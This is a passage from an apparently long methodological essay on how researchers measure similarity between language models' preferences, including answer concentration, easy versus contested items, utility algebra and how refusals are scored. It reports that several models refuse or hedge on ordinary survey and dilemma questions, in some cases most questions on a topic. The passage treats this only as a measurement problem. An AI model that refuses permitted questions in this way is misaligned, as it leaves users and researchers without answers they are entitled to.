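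But models also differ in how unusual their answers are when they don't pick the favorite. For Claude Opus 4.5, 82% of its distinct alternatives were the second or third most common answer in the category, compared with 18% for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. Two models that usually pick the runner-up will often match, because the runner-up is usually the same across models. For example, "mustard" made up 91% of the condiment answers other than "ketchup". Once the third test also accounted for this difference, no pair stood out.

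Parikh also pooled the pairs by family, because a single pair shares too few rare answers for the test to detect much. Each pair's score adds up how often the two models give the same uncommon answer. Each answer is weighted by −log₂ of its share of the total, so rarer answers count for more. For example, an answer that makes up one sixteenth of the total has a weight of 4. If one model gives that answer in every run and the other in half of its runs, the pair scores 2 for that question.

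Pairs of models from the same family scored 6.01 points higher on average than pairs from different families. To find out how much of this gap came from a shared tendency to give more or less popular answers, Parikh kept each answer's approximate popularity (favorite, second or third, or lower) and randomly redrew the word itself. The gap was then 2.66 points, with a standard deviation of 0.04. More than half of the original gap therefore comes from models in the same family choosing the same specific words.

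In the nearest-neighbor test, 56 of the 93 models with at least one relative in the study had a relative as their most similar model, compared with an expected 43. The expected count is higher than random picking would give because relatives tend to have similar habits. Even in the GPT family, the largest with 16 models, a neighbor picked at random would be a relative only 14% of the time. The excess of 13 is about six standard deviations, but the other 37 models were closest to a model from another family.

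The same approach would work for utilities. Researchers could remove the common profile, estimate how much similarity comes from general tendencies such as decisiveness, and then check whether related models are still more similar than that baseline predicts.

### How concentrated are people's answers?

Parikh also compared the models with people, using published surveys of US undergraduates from around 2004. Across the 20 categories in both sources, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first responses. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. For trees, "oak" made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of people's.

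The comparison isn't exact. The students listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used the first one, while the models gave only one word. The 20 categories also tend to have stronger favorites than the full set of 96, where the median share was 58%. The survey's wording differed from the original prompts for six categories, so Parikh retested 44 models with the survey's wording.

Another difference is that each person answered once, while each model could answer up to eight times, which mixes variation within a model with variation between models. To address this, Parikh gave each model one vote, its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The gap widened slightly, to 75% for models and 34% for people. A broader human sample would probably have been more varied than one group of American students, which would widen the gap further.

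One exception was the question that asked for a country, where the students' answers were much more concentrated than the models'. Of the students, 66% named the United States, mostly because it was their own country, while the models spread their answers across Japan, France, Canada and others. The difference on this question therefore depends heavily on which people were sampled.

### Do the groups follow developer, size or generation?

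A model's developer is often the best predictor of which other models share its preferences, but the evidence is uneven. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* compared how 12 models handled conflicts between principles and found that they differed clearly by developer on most values. Claude models emphasized ethical responsibility, Gemini emphasized emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok emphasized efficiency. The pattern was more mixed for other values, such as business effectiveness and social equity. The study included five Claude models and five from OpenAI, but only one Gemini and one Grok, so it can't show whether Google's or xAI's models form a group. It also used Claude 4 Opus to list the values that each model expressed distinctively, so the results reveal little about how much the models have in common.

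Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer explained more of the variation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. The models were much more alike in coordination and competition games. Whether models group by developer can therefore depend on which games a study includes.

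Cooperation also changed a lot between generations. It fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The OpenAI comparison mixes generation with size, since Nano models are smaller than Minis, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. The 30-point gap between Anthropic's small Haiku models and its larger ones could come partly from their opponents, since the larger models played only against fixed strategies, while the Haikus also played against other models.

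Affonso also tested whether models from the same developer group together, based on the text they wrote while deciding. The overall silhouette score was 0.001, which suggests no grouping, but scores differed widely between developers. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48, while the OpenAI models in the main experiment scored between −0.54 and −0.68, so they were closer to another developer's models than to one another. Reporting a separate score for each developer is therefore better than relying on the average.

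Updates can also move a model from one group to another. Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, asked 52 models whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. They summarized each model with nine numbers, such as how strongly it favored pedestrians over passengers, then applied principal component analysis and clustering. Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell into a group that favored passengers, while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell into one that favored pedestrians. Haiku and Sonnet swapped groups between versions, so neither size nor generation explains the split.

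Gemini 1.5 Flash made a similar switch. On a scale from −1 to 1, its preference for pedestrians went from −0.7 to 0.7 in an update that kept the same model name. With only nine numbers per model, a swing this large could move a model to another group even if its other preferences stayed the same. GPT-4's choices, by contrast, hardly changed between March 2023 and January 2024.

Size mattered more among open-weight models, where Ahmad and Takemoto found that larger models were closer to human preferences. This also limits how far apart the larger models can be, since two models close to human preferences must be fairly close to each other. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* covered mostly older models, and its tree did not consistently group them by size or developer. GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large were neighbors, but another group combined Bloom, Llama 3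 8B and a tiny OPT model.

*The One-Word Census* also found an inconsistent trend across model generations. Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers, but several of Claude's fifth-generation models moved away from the consensus. Across six developers, release order had a correlation of −0.27 with how unusual a model's answers were. When Parikh compared only models of similar size, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero.

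Some studies find that models share a core of preferences instead of forming separate groups. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2024) gave 39 models repeated choices about five moral questions and kept the seven whose answers were consistent enough to suggest stable preferences. Seror then mixed random samples of the seven models' answers 500 times. A single set of preferences could account for both models in a pair 24% to 48% of the time, depending on the pair.

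Seror linked two models whenever the similarity of their preferences exceeded a threshold. At 25%, all the models except Llama 3.2 1B were connected, six of the seven. At 35%, both Llama models were isolated and several other links had disappeared. The same data can therefore look like one community or several, depending on the threshold. A baseline from models with unrelated preferences would help show which threshold is meaningful.

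*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) reports that models rely on different moral foundations from one another and from a representative sample of people, and that the differences grow with capability. If the differences between models grow, as well as their differences from people, this conflicts with the trend in *Utility Engineering*. The two studies use very different questions, so both could be right.

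The format of the question can also change how similar models look. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) gave GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models a choice of six actions, each representing a different moral foundation. The models had very similar profiles, choosing care and fairness most often and rarely choosing sanctity or loyalty. But when asked about one action at a time, the GPT family and Llama 3 70B no longer fit this pattern. GPT-4o agreed with sanctity relatively often, and Llama 3 70B rejected the appeals to authority it had often chosen from the list of six.

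## How the choice of outcomes and easy items raises similarity

Adding a few disasters and windfalls to a list of outcomes usually makes models' preferences look more similar. Nearly every model ranks asteroid strikes low and large sums of money high, so these outcomes increase measured agreement but reveal little about how the models differ. Simple algebra gives the size of the effect.

### The common profile

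We can split each model's utility for an outcome into two parts:

u_m(i) = c(i) + d_m(i)

Here c(i) is the common profile, the average utility of outcome i over all the models. The distinctive part, d_m(i), is model m's utility for outcome i minus that average. V_c and V_d are the variances of the common profile and of a model's distinctive part across the outcomes on the list. For simplicity, we assume that V_d is the same for every model.

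Suppose that two models' distinctive parts are unrelated to each other and to the common profile. Their utilities then vary together only through the common profile, so their covariance is V_c. Each model's own variance is V_c + V_d. On a long list, we should therefore expect a correlation of

r = V_c / (V_c + V_d)

Researchers can change V_c a lot through their choice of outcomes. Suppose a list of 100 policies has V_c = 0.25 and V_d = 0.75. We then add disasters with a common utility of −3 and windfalls with a common utility of 3, which are roughly the ends of the range in *Utility Engineering*. We assume that models differ about these new outcomes as much as they do about the policies.

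| Outcome set | V_c | V_d | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 policies | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| The policies, 2 disasters and 2 windfalls | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| The policies, 10 disasters and 10 windfalls | 1.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Adding just four outcomes raises the correlation from 0.25 to 0.44. The six-outcome example from the theory section is an extreme case, since its four policies alone have a correlation of −1. Rank measures rise too. If the utilities are normally distributed around the common profile, Kendall's tau rises from about 0.16 for the policies alone to 0.39 for the longest list.

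This suggests a mundane reason why similarity might rise with capability. Suppose weak models respond to the common profile only half as strongly as strong models do, perhaps because they misread some outcomes. Their V_c is then a quarter as large. On the longest list, the expected correlation is 0.36 between weak models and 0.69 between strong ones, even though the strong models' distinctive preferences are still unrelated to one another. On the policies alone, it rises from 0.08 to 0.25.

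Some pairs of models will have related distinctive parts, for example because they come from the same developer. If ρ is the correlation between the distinctive parts, the formula becomes

r = (V_c + ρV_d) / (V_c + V_d)

Easy items make ρ harder to detect. A pair with ρ = 0.2 has an expected correlation of 0.40 on the policies, compared with 0.25 for an unrelated pair. On the longest list, the two figures are 0.76 and 0.69, so modest measurement noise could hide the difference.

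### What a kayak and an asteroid can reveal

Mazeika and colleagues print 20 of their 500 outcomes as examples. Some are easy to rank. The asteroid belongs at the bottom, $500,000 belongs above $10, and most people would rather become Google's chief technology officer than a fry cook at McDonald's. Others are matters of taste, such as receiving a horse or spending an hour on an essay about Hume. Only three are clearly matters of public debate: a national carbon tax, a 2% rise in interest rates, and Japanese citizenship for some AIs.

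Twenty outcomes form 190 pairs. The asteroid appears in 19 of them, and only three consist of two publicly disputed outcomes.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) adapted part of the full set of outcomes for a test of coherence, and their paper, *Incoherent Values?*, lists many of the outcomes they left out. These include 17 sums of money, from $1 to $100 million. Two models that prefer more money to less will have a rank correlation of 1 on these 17 outcomes, whatever else they prefer.

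The list also includes outcomes that people strongly disagree about, such as a 15% flat income tax, a Texas law allowing people to carry guns openly without a permit, and a 20% increase in the number of Muslims, Hindus or Jews in the world. Anyone with the fitted utilities could compute a separate correlation for these outcomes without querying the models again.

A broad list like this is good for testing whether one utility function can describe a model's choices across unrelated subjects. It could also reveal a model with very strange preferences, such as one that ranked the asteroid highly. It is worse for measuring how similar ordinary models are, because the extreme outcomes dominate the comparison. Adaptive sampling doesn't solve this, because the asteroid still has its full weight in the cosine.

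### Competence, common sense and contested values

Two models may agree on an item simply because both understand the question. If the options are $10 and $500,000, almost any competent model will choose the larger sum, whatever its values.

Ajayi and colleagues measured this kind of competence. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each of 100 outcomes, forming seven-step ladders. On the project's website, MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, one ladder is built around "A human is happy for ten minutes". The worst version is a faint flicker of contentment, and the best is happiness more intense than the person has ever felt. When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average.

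The 97.3% figure is partly a result of how the researchers chose the ladders. They started with 146 and kept only those that passed three checks by another model, GPT-5.5. One check required GPT-5.5 to choose the better step at least 95% of the time, so the figure covers only ladders that were easy for at least one strong model.

As with exam questions, models can agree on such items just because they are competent. Accuracy ranged from 90.8% for the small Ministral 3B to 99.4% for GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned on. If mistakes are unrelated, two models with the lower accuracy would agree on 83% of these questions and two with the higher accuracy on 99%, whether or not they share any contested values.

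Two models can also agree because both have learned human common sense. Preferring a fall in poverty to an asteroid strike requires values, since an agent with perfectly coherent preferences could prefer the asteroid. But nearly all people prefer the fall in poverty, so two models that imitate people reasonably well will prefer it too.

Agreement of this kind may not extend to harder questions. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared human and model judgments on 500 moral questions and asked for the reasons behind each judgment. Models often gave the same verdict as most annotators but differed from them in how much they relied on considerations such as harm, respect and keeping promises. Two choosers who condemn a broken promise for different reasons may well disagree when keeping the promise would hurt someone.

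Similarity is most informative on questions about contested values, such as whether a carbon tax is a good idea, because we can't predict similarity there from competence or common sense.

Models can put even items that test only competence in the wrong order when they compare those items with something else. Ajayi and colleagues also had models compare every step of each ladder with 30 fixed outcomes. As the steps improve, the chance that a model picks the ladder's outcome over a given fixed one should never fall. This held for only 59.5% of the seven-step curves, averaged over 16 model configurations. In an example from MINT, GLM-4.5 chose between a person's happiness and saving one alligator from death, and it became less likely to choose the happiness at two points where the happiness grew more intense.

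The curves were in order less often for contested subjects. With reasoning turned off, the average was 38% for personal freedom and 40% for religion, compared with 68% for life and species. This is weak evidence about the subjects, because personal freedom had only three ladders, religion one, and life and species four. A curve also counts as in order if the model always or never picks the ladder's outcome. But if models answer less consistently about contested subjects, that inconsistency will also lower their correlations on those subjects.

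### Studies that separate easy and contested items

In an early study of this kind, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models 687 moral scenarios with a clearly preferable action, such as braking for a pedestrian, and 680 in which both actions had serious drawbacks. Most models favored the commonsense action in the easy scenarios, and most were uncertain in the ambiguous ones.

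A few models had clear preferences even in the ambiguous scenarios. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 had correlations of at least 0.75 with one another, but no higher than 0.28 with a group of open-source and AI21 models. Ambiguous scenarios can therefore reveal both strong similarity and near independence between models, which a test made up of easy scenarios might have missed. The correlations cover only the models that answered consistently and confidently, not all 28 models.

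In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five recent models from different developers. Overall agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. Madur then used the models' own disagreements to decide which scenarios were contested. Alpha was 1.00 for the 79 scenarios on which all five models gave the same verdict and 0.08 for the 21 on which at least one differed.

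Madur points out that the 1.00 is "mechanical, not a finding". The 0.08 is largely mechanical too. When five models disagree, they must split 4–1 or 3–2, so either six or four of the ten pairs agree. The disputed scenarios averaged 5.4 agreeing pairs, near the top of this range. Even if every split had been 4–1, alpha could not have been much above 0.2, so an alpha near zero on these 21 scenarios doesn't show that the models answer hard moral questions independently.

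The same selection affects another of Madur's results. When the models reasoned before answering, the average number of agreeing pairs on the disputed scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Some increase was likely even if reasoning had no particular tendency to bring the models together, because Madur had picked scenarios on which the models disagreed when they answered without reasoning, and any change in the answers could produce new agreement. Alpha over all the scenarios rose only from 0.78 to 0.79.

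Sorting items by how much people disagree avoids this problem. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned statements from personality questionnaires into 2,262 requests for advice, each with two possible actions. Ten people chose an action for each request. The researchers told the models to commit to a single recommendation, and another model matched each recommendation to one of the two actions.

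The comparison between models used one answer from each of ten models from different families. Even where people were split about evenly, the majority among the models never averaged less than 83%. With ten coin flips, the majority would average 62%. An average of 83% means that at least 69% of pairs of models agreed, compared with 50% for coin flips. This is good evidence that models share some leanings on questions that divide people.

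Ten people are too few to determine reliably whether a scenario is contested. If 70% of the public favors one action, a sample of ten will split 5–5 about one time in ten. Some scenarios that appear contested therefore have a clear majority answer that models could have learned. Having more people judge each scenario would reduce this error.

Items that are easy for people aren't always easy for models. Even when people strongly agreed on an action, some frontier models recommended the opposite in 15–20% of cases, and smaller models did so more often. Taubenfeld and colleagues suggest that models share some of these departures from human consensus, such as encouraging emotional expression where people favor composure. Shared departures are particularly informative because imitating common sense can't explain them.

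*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model judgments of real moral dilemmas, using 1,618 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The share of human commenters who found the behavior acceptable was close to the share of model answers that did when commenters agreed with each other, but when commenters were almost evenly split, the average gap was about 0.34 for GPT models and 0.3 for a panel of several models.

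Part of this is arithmetic, because a model that always gives the same verdict on an evenly split dilemma has a gap of 0.5, whichever verdict it gives. The gap also measures how far models are from people, so it can't show how far apart the models are. Even the best models often defaulted to a single verdict, usually "acceptable", which would make them agree with one another while they diverge from people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) has the same limitation. It found that models often choose the same kidney recipient as most people in clear cases but diverge sharply from people in contested ones.

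| Study | Who decides what is contested | Easy items | Contested items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherrer and colleagues | The researchers, with annotators checking the easy scenarios | Most models choose the commonsense action | Correlations of at least 0.75 within one group of four models, and at most 0.28 between them and another group |
| Madur | The models being compared | Alpha of 1.00, by construction | Alpha of 0.08, mostly by construction |
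| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Ten people per scenario | Some frontier models miss the human consensus in 15–20% of cases | At least 83% of models on the same side |
| Russo and colleagues | Reddit commenters | Models close to people | Gap from people of about 0.3 |

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided most easy items by using 5,728 dilemmas from people asking for advice online. GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose one of two options, and GPT-4o labeled the main value behind each option. All three models preferred exploration and growth to kindness and connection. Three random choosers would all lean the same way on this comparison a quarter of the time, but the pattern also held across four forums with different subjects. This suggests that models can still share leanings when easy items are removed, although a shared ranking of broad values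 doesn't show how often the models gave the same advice.

Preferences on contested items also tend to be harder to measure. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reused the scenarios from Scherrer and colleagues and changed only the type of question. Most models answered the easy scenarios consistently across question types, but were much less consistent on the ambiguous ones. A low correlation between models on contested items may therefore reflect unstable answers as well as different values.

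### What psychologists learned from comparing people

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1950s, when they measured how well people understood others by asking them to guess someone else's answers to a questionnaire. Lee Cronbach pointed out in 1955 that anyone who knows how the average person answers will do well at this, even with no insight into the individual. He separated this "stereotype accuracy" from knowledge of how particular people differ.

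In 2008, Michael Furr applied similar reasoning to personality profiles, distinguishing the overall similarity of two profiles from their distinctive similarity, which remains after the average profile is removed. Normativeness measures how closely a person's profile resembles the average one.

Dustin Wood and Furr warned in 2016 that the average personality profile is usually also a desirable one, so well-adjusted people tend to resemble almost everyone. Researchers who find that similar couples are happier may only be finding that well-adjusted people have happier relationships. Similarly, more capable language models may give more sensible answers, which would bring them closer to the common profile and so to one another. A study of convergence should therefore report how both normativeness and similarity change with capability.

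### Why subtracting the average can mislead

A straightforward way to measure distinctive similarity is to subtract each outcome's average utility across models from each model's utility for that outcome, then correlate the remainders. These correlations are problematic because the remainders for each outcome must add up to zero across the models.

Suppose there are M models, each remainder has variance V, and the average covariance between two remainders is C. The sum of all the remainders is always zero, so its variance is zero too:

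0 = MV + M(M − 1)C

Solving for C gives −V/(M − 1), which means that the average correlation is

−1 / (M − 1)

For two models, average distinctive similarity is always −1, because one must be above their joint average by exactly as much as the other is below it. For five models it is −0.25, and for 23 models it is about −0.045, whether the models are nearly identical or very different. The average therefore can't show whether a whole group is converging. Distinctive similarity can only show which pairs are more similar than others in the same group.

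Leaving the pair out of the average doesn't fully solve this. We would then subtract the same imperfect estimate of the common profile from both models, and its random error would make their remainders look alike. If the models' distinctive parts are unrelated, the expected correlation becomes +1/(M − 1), so the bias has the same size but the opposite sign. We can avoid it by dividing the other models into two random halves, then subtracting one half's average from the first model in the pair and the other half's average from the second. If the group contains many related models, such as several versions of Qwen, they should stay in the same half.

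As with the consensus-corrected score, the average over a large sample of people is another option, and it has little random error.

Researchers should also put the utilities on the same scale before subtracting the common profile. Suppose two models both have utilities twice as spread out as the average model's, but their distinctive parts are unrelated. After subtraction, each model's remainder still contains a full copy of the common profile, so the two remainders would have a correlation of about 0.36 on the longest list in the table at the start of this section.

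### Do the models evaluate an outcome or a piece of news?

An outcome may mean different things to different models, although we have so far assumed otherwise. The prompt in *Utility Engineering* describes the two options as "observations about the state of the world", and critics argued that a model may therefore treat each option as news and judge everything it implies.

The dispute began when Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. One critic objected that such a figure may not measure the value of a life at all. News that doctors saved someone in Nigeria from malaria is good, because malaria is common there, but the same news about someone in the United States might make us worry about an outbreak. Preferring the Nigerian news doesn't imply valuing Nigerian lives more. The critic also found that the gaps between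 countries shrank a lot when the prompt made clear that only one of the two events would happen.

The team replied that it had meant the outcomes to be read as news. It considered the malaria example irrelevant to its questions, which mention only terminal illness, because people everywhere die of terminal illnesses. It had also tried adding that the patients "would otherwise die", which barely changed the utilities. The team agreed that it should have been clearer about whether the options excluded each other, and expected different wording to change the utilities somewhat.

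I think the critics are right that the result depends on what a model infers, and the reply doesn't fully explain why the change of wording mattered. This affects similarity measurements mainly because shared beliefs can look like shared preferences. Two models that know the same facts about where malaria is common will draw the same conclusions from the news, which adds to the common profile. Models that make different assumptions about the current state of the world may seem to disagree about values when they only disagree about facts.

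Researchers could test this by asking each question two ways. One version would present the outcomes as news, and the other would state the background facts and ask which single outcome the model would bring about. If the similarity between models changed a lot between the two versions, part of the original figure would come from beliefs.

### The case for keeping easy items

Agreement on easy items, such as preferring falling poverty to an asteroid strike, is a real similarity between models. A list without easy items couldn't distinguish a group of models with ordinary human values from a group in which some models wanted the asteroid strike. It would also miss changes such as a new model no longer sharing an uncontroversial preference.

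Choosing only contested items can build in disagreement, just as choosing easy ones builds in agreement. Madur's 21 disputed scenarios are the clearest example, but a researcher would create a milder version of the problem by testing a long list on a few models and dropping the questions they all answered alike. Sorting items by human disagreement is safer because it doesn't force models to disagree. In the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, the scenarios that split people evenly mostly didn't split the models.

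The right mix of items depends on what we want to find out. We need catastrophes on the list to learn whether models would all avoid one. If we want to know whether people would get different political advice by switching models, the list should include political questions, ideally in about the proportions that people ask them.

### What to report

Researchers should decide how to sample outcomes before they see any model's answers. For example, they can list the categories they want to cover, decide how many outcomes each should have, and draw those outcomes at random from a larger pool. They should use the same outcomes for every model. Otherwise, a trend across model generations could come from a change in the questions.

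Researchers should also report similarity separately for items that test competence, items on which nearly all people agree, and contested items. People outside the study should sort the items, with enough people judging each item to tell a 50–50 split from a 70–30 one. Reporting V_c and V_d for each class would help readers see whether a high correlation comes from closer agreement or from a wider range of outcomes.

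If a study combines the classes into one number, it should state the weights. Suppose two models have correlations of 0.95 on competence items, 0.80 on common-sense items and 0.30 on contested ones. Weighting the classes equally gives an average of 0.68. If the list is 60% competence items, 30% common-sense items and 10% contested ones, weighting by the number of items gives 0.84. Near-duplicates also affect the weighting, because 17 sums of money count 17 times in an unweighted correlation even though they test a single preference. A simple check is to remove one category at a time and recompute the similarity. If it falls sharply without the money or the disasters, the study should report this so that readers can take it into account when comparing the figure with one from another list.

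## Refusals, neutral answers and answer format

Even a well-chosen list of outcomes gives a misleading comparison if the models decline to answer some of the questions. A model may refuse, reply "equal" or "it depends" where the format allows it, or answer "A" regardless of which outcome is listed first. Researchers have to decide how to count each of these replies, and their choice can change measured agreement by 30 percentage points or more.

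### Four rules for a refusal

Suppose two models receive the same 100 forced-choice questions. They refuse the same 60, and they pick the same option on 20 of the other 40.

| Rule | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Count a shared refusal as a match | (20 + 60) / 100 | 80% |
| Drop refused questions | 20 / 40 | 50% |
| Score each refusal as 50–50 | (20 + 30) / 100 | 50% |
| Force a choice | (20 + 0 to 60) / 100 | 20% to 80% |

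The 80% agreement across all questions is how often someone who switched models would get the same kind of reply. The 50% agreement on answered questions is what two models choosing independently would reach, so it isn't evidence of shared preferences. These models are similar only in what they refuse, and correcting for chance doesn't remove that similarity. If each model splits its 40 answers evenly between "A" and "B", Cohen's kappa is 0.64 over the three possible replies ("A", "B" or a refusal) but zero on the answered questions alone.

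The 50–50 rule counts each shared refusal as half a match. Here it gives the same result as dropping shared refusals only because the models matched on exactly half of the questions they answered. If they had matched on 36 of the 40, dropping shared refusals would give 90% and the 50–50 rule would give 66%. If choice probabilities were compared instead, two refusals recorded as 0.5 would count as perfect agreement.

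Many researchers force a choice because, as *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, models tend to give hedged or evasive answers to open questions, but a model may still refuse. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 for single-letter answers to dilemmas about values. It refused 74 of 720 times when they queried it through Anthropic's API, and never when they used the company's subscription command-line tool. In a separate run, adding a system prompt typical of AI agents cut refusals from 85 to zero. Two studies of the same model could therefore have different amounts of missing data just because they used different software to access it.

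### Effects on fitted utilities

A utility fit needs a preference or a tie for each pair, so researchers can't count refusals as matches at this stage. They can drop the refusals, score them as 50–50, or press the model for an answer.

Dropping refusals distorts results most when only one of the two possible answers triggers a refusal. Suppose a model is willing to praise a politician but not to rank anyone above them. Researchers compare this politician with ten people the model rates lower and ten it rates higher. The model picks the politician in the first ten comparisons and refuses the other ten. If the refusals are dropped, the politician has ten wins and no losses. A Bradley-Terry fit then has no finite best estimate of the politician's score, and the software puts it as high as its settings allow. The 50–50 rule gives a win rate of 75%, although the model's ratings imply 50%.

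If two models share this habit, the politician appears near the top of both lists, which makes the models' preferences look more similar than they are. If only one model has it, the lists differ in a way that may not reflect a difference in preferences.

A model might also refuse every comparison that includes a particular outcome. Dropping the refusals then leaves no data on that outcome, so its estimated utility depends on the software's defaults. Under the 50–50 rule, a Bradley-Terry model puts the outcome near the middle of the scale. A Thurstonian model can instead fit the ties by giving the outcome a very large standard deviation, which leaves its mean almost undetermined. The outcome would then add noise to any comparison between models.

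*Poli-Bias* (2026) measured one-sided refusals outside forced-choice tests by giving models two versions of the same question about an international conflict. The share of pairs in which a model fully refused only one version ranged from 0% for Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Small 3.2 to 18% for Qwen3.5 122B.

In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models how they would feel about living or working with people of different nationalities and mental health histories. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Dropping the refusals removed this difference from the data. Keeping them was misleading, because the scoring tools that could distinguish biased answers from unbiased ones mostly rated refusals as unbiased, which made the group that Llama refused to discuss more often look better treated.

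The Center for AI Safety drops refusals from the fit behind its dashboard. If a model picks a different person when their order is reversed, the fit gives each person one win, which pulls their scores closer together. The downloadable results label both cases "tie", so anyone who computes choice agreement from these files should separate them. Otherwise, shared refusals could count as shared indifference. If a model refuses in only one order, the fit includes only its answer from the other order, so position bias no longer cancels out.

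### Which questions are left

Dropping refusals also changes the mix of easy and contested questions, which can shift measured agreement even when the models' preferences stay the same. Suppose two models agree on 95% of 50 easy questions and 55% of 50 contested ones, or 75% overall. If both refuse 40 of the contested questions, agreement on the remaining 60 rises to 88%. If both refuse 40 of the easy ones, perhaps because those questions mention death or violence, agreement falls to 62%.

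Models often refuse contested questions in particular. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, had scripted users discuss political topics with systems from six developers and then ask for a direct answer. Five of the six refused between 76% and 100% of the time on abortion. On climate change, five never refused and the sixth did so 16% of the time. A study that pooled these topics and dropped refusals would mostly be measuring agreement about settled science. (Timoneda counts a reply as a refusal if it sets out both sides without taking one.)

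People also skip some of the questions that models refuse. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models with respondents to a European survey. Of the two questions that people most often left unanswered, one asked where they placed themselves on the left-right scale, and the other asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. The main analysis excluded both questions for all models because at least one model refused each of them completely.

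Scoring refusals as the midpoint of the scale keeps those questions in the comparison but can hide large disagreements. Timoneda measured positions on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). When the models took a position with strongly conservative users, DeepSeek's answers averaged about 0.1 and Mistral's about 6.7. But DeepSeek took a position in only 16% of its replies to these users, and Mistral in 9%. Scoring every refusal as 5 changes the averages to 4.2 and 5.1 and shrinks the gap from 6.6 points to 0.9.

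Scoring refusals as midpoint answers can also create differences. Google's Gemma mostly refused climate questions from skeptical users. Its actual answers moved by only 0.20 points for each step in the user's views, but scoring refusals as 5 raised the figure to 0.69.

The size of the distortion depends on the similarity measure. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave models 75 policy questions from a Swiss voting guide and coded a firm no as 0, a firm yes as 100, and a missing answer as 50. The study's agreement score is 100 × (1 − the average squared difference / 100²). On a single question, a missing answer therefore scores 75 against a firm yes or a firm no, and two missing answers score 100.

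Barmettler limited the effect of refusals by excluding four models that refused more than 25% of the questions, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 84%. Models were to the left of the average member of parliament for every value tested as a substitute for missing answers. But the tight cluster Barmettler found includes only models that answered most of the questions, not all 72 that the study queried.

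### Allowing "equal" and "it depends"

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested the effect of letting models give a neutral answer instead of having to refuse. They ranked 16 values for each of 24 models, once from the model's stated priorities and once from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. Chiu and colleagues had used the same values and dilemmas.

In the forced version, the model had to choose one of the two values or actions. In the expanded version, it could also answer "equal" or "it depends". GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies into categories, and the team left neutral answers out of the rankings. They computed the Spearman correlation between each model's rankings from the two versions.

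When the stated questions allowed neutral answers, models gave them between 48% and 100% of the time. In the dilemmas, behavior varied more by model family. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly kept choosing an action, Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" about 70% of the time, and versions of the 8B Mistral 3 model were neutral in nearly every dilemma.

| Where neutral answers were allowed | Correlation between a model's two rankings | Relation of that correlation to capability |
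|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | ρ = −0.20 |
| Stated questions only | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | ρ = 0.58 |
| Stated questions and dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models | ρ = −0.04 |

The last column uses the 16 models that had scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Only the 0.58 correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the Pearson correlation for the same data was 0.42 (p = 0.11), which weakens the evidence.

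Mahajan and colleagues argue that the correlations are higher because neutral answers filter out weak preferences. A model forced to choose between two values it ranks about equally will answer almost arbitrarily, which adds noise to the stated ranking. Differences in wording may also have contributed. The forced version reproduced the protocol of Chiu and colleagues, which includes questions about which value is more important to uphold, while the expanded questions asked which value should have priority when the two conflict.

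The drop in the last row has a simpler cause, which is too few usable answers. Sixteen values form 240 ordered pairs, and five wordings of each make 1,200 stated questions. A model that is neutral 98% of the time leaves just 24 usable answers, so each value appears in about three. The dilemmas also yield too few answers if a model rarely picks an action. Mahajan and colleagues left out models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a ranking can be unreliable well below that limit.

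The team also put each model's own stated ranking in the system prompt and told it to follow that order in the dilemmas. This rarely brought the two rankings closer together, and for the Claude models it consistently moved them further apart.

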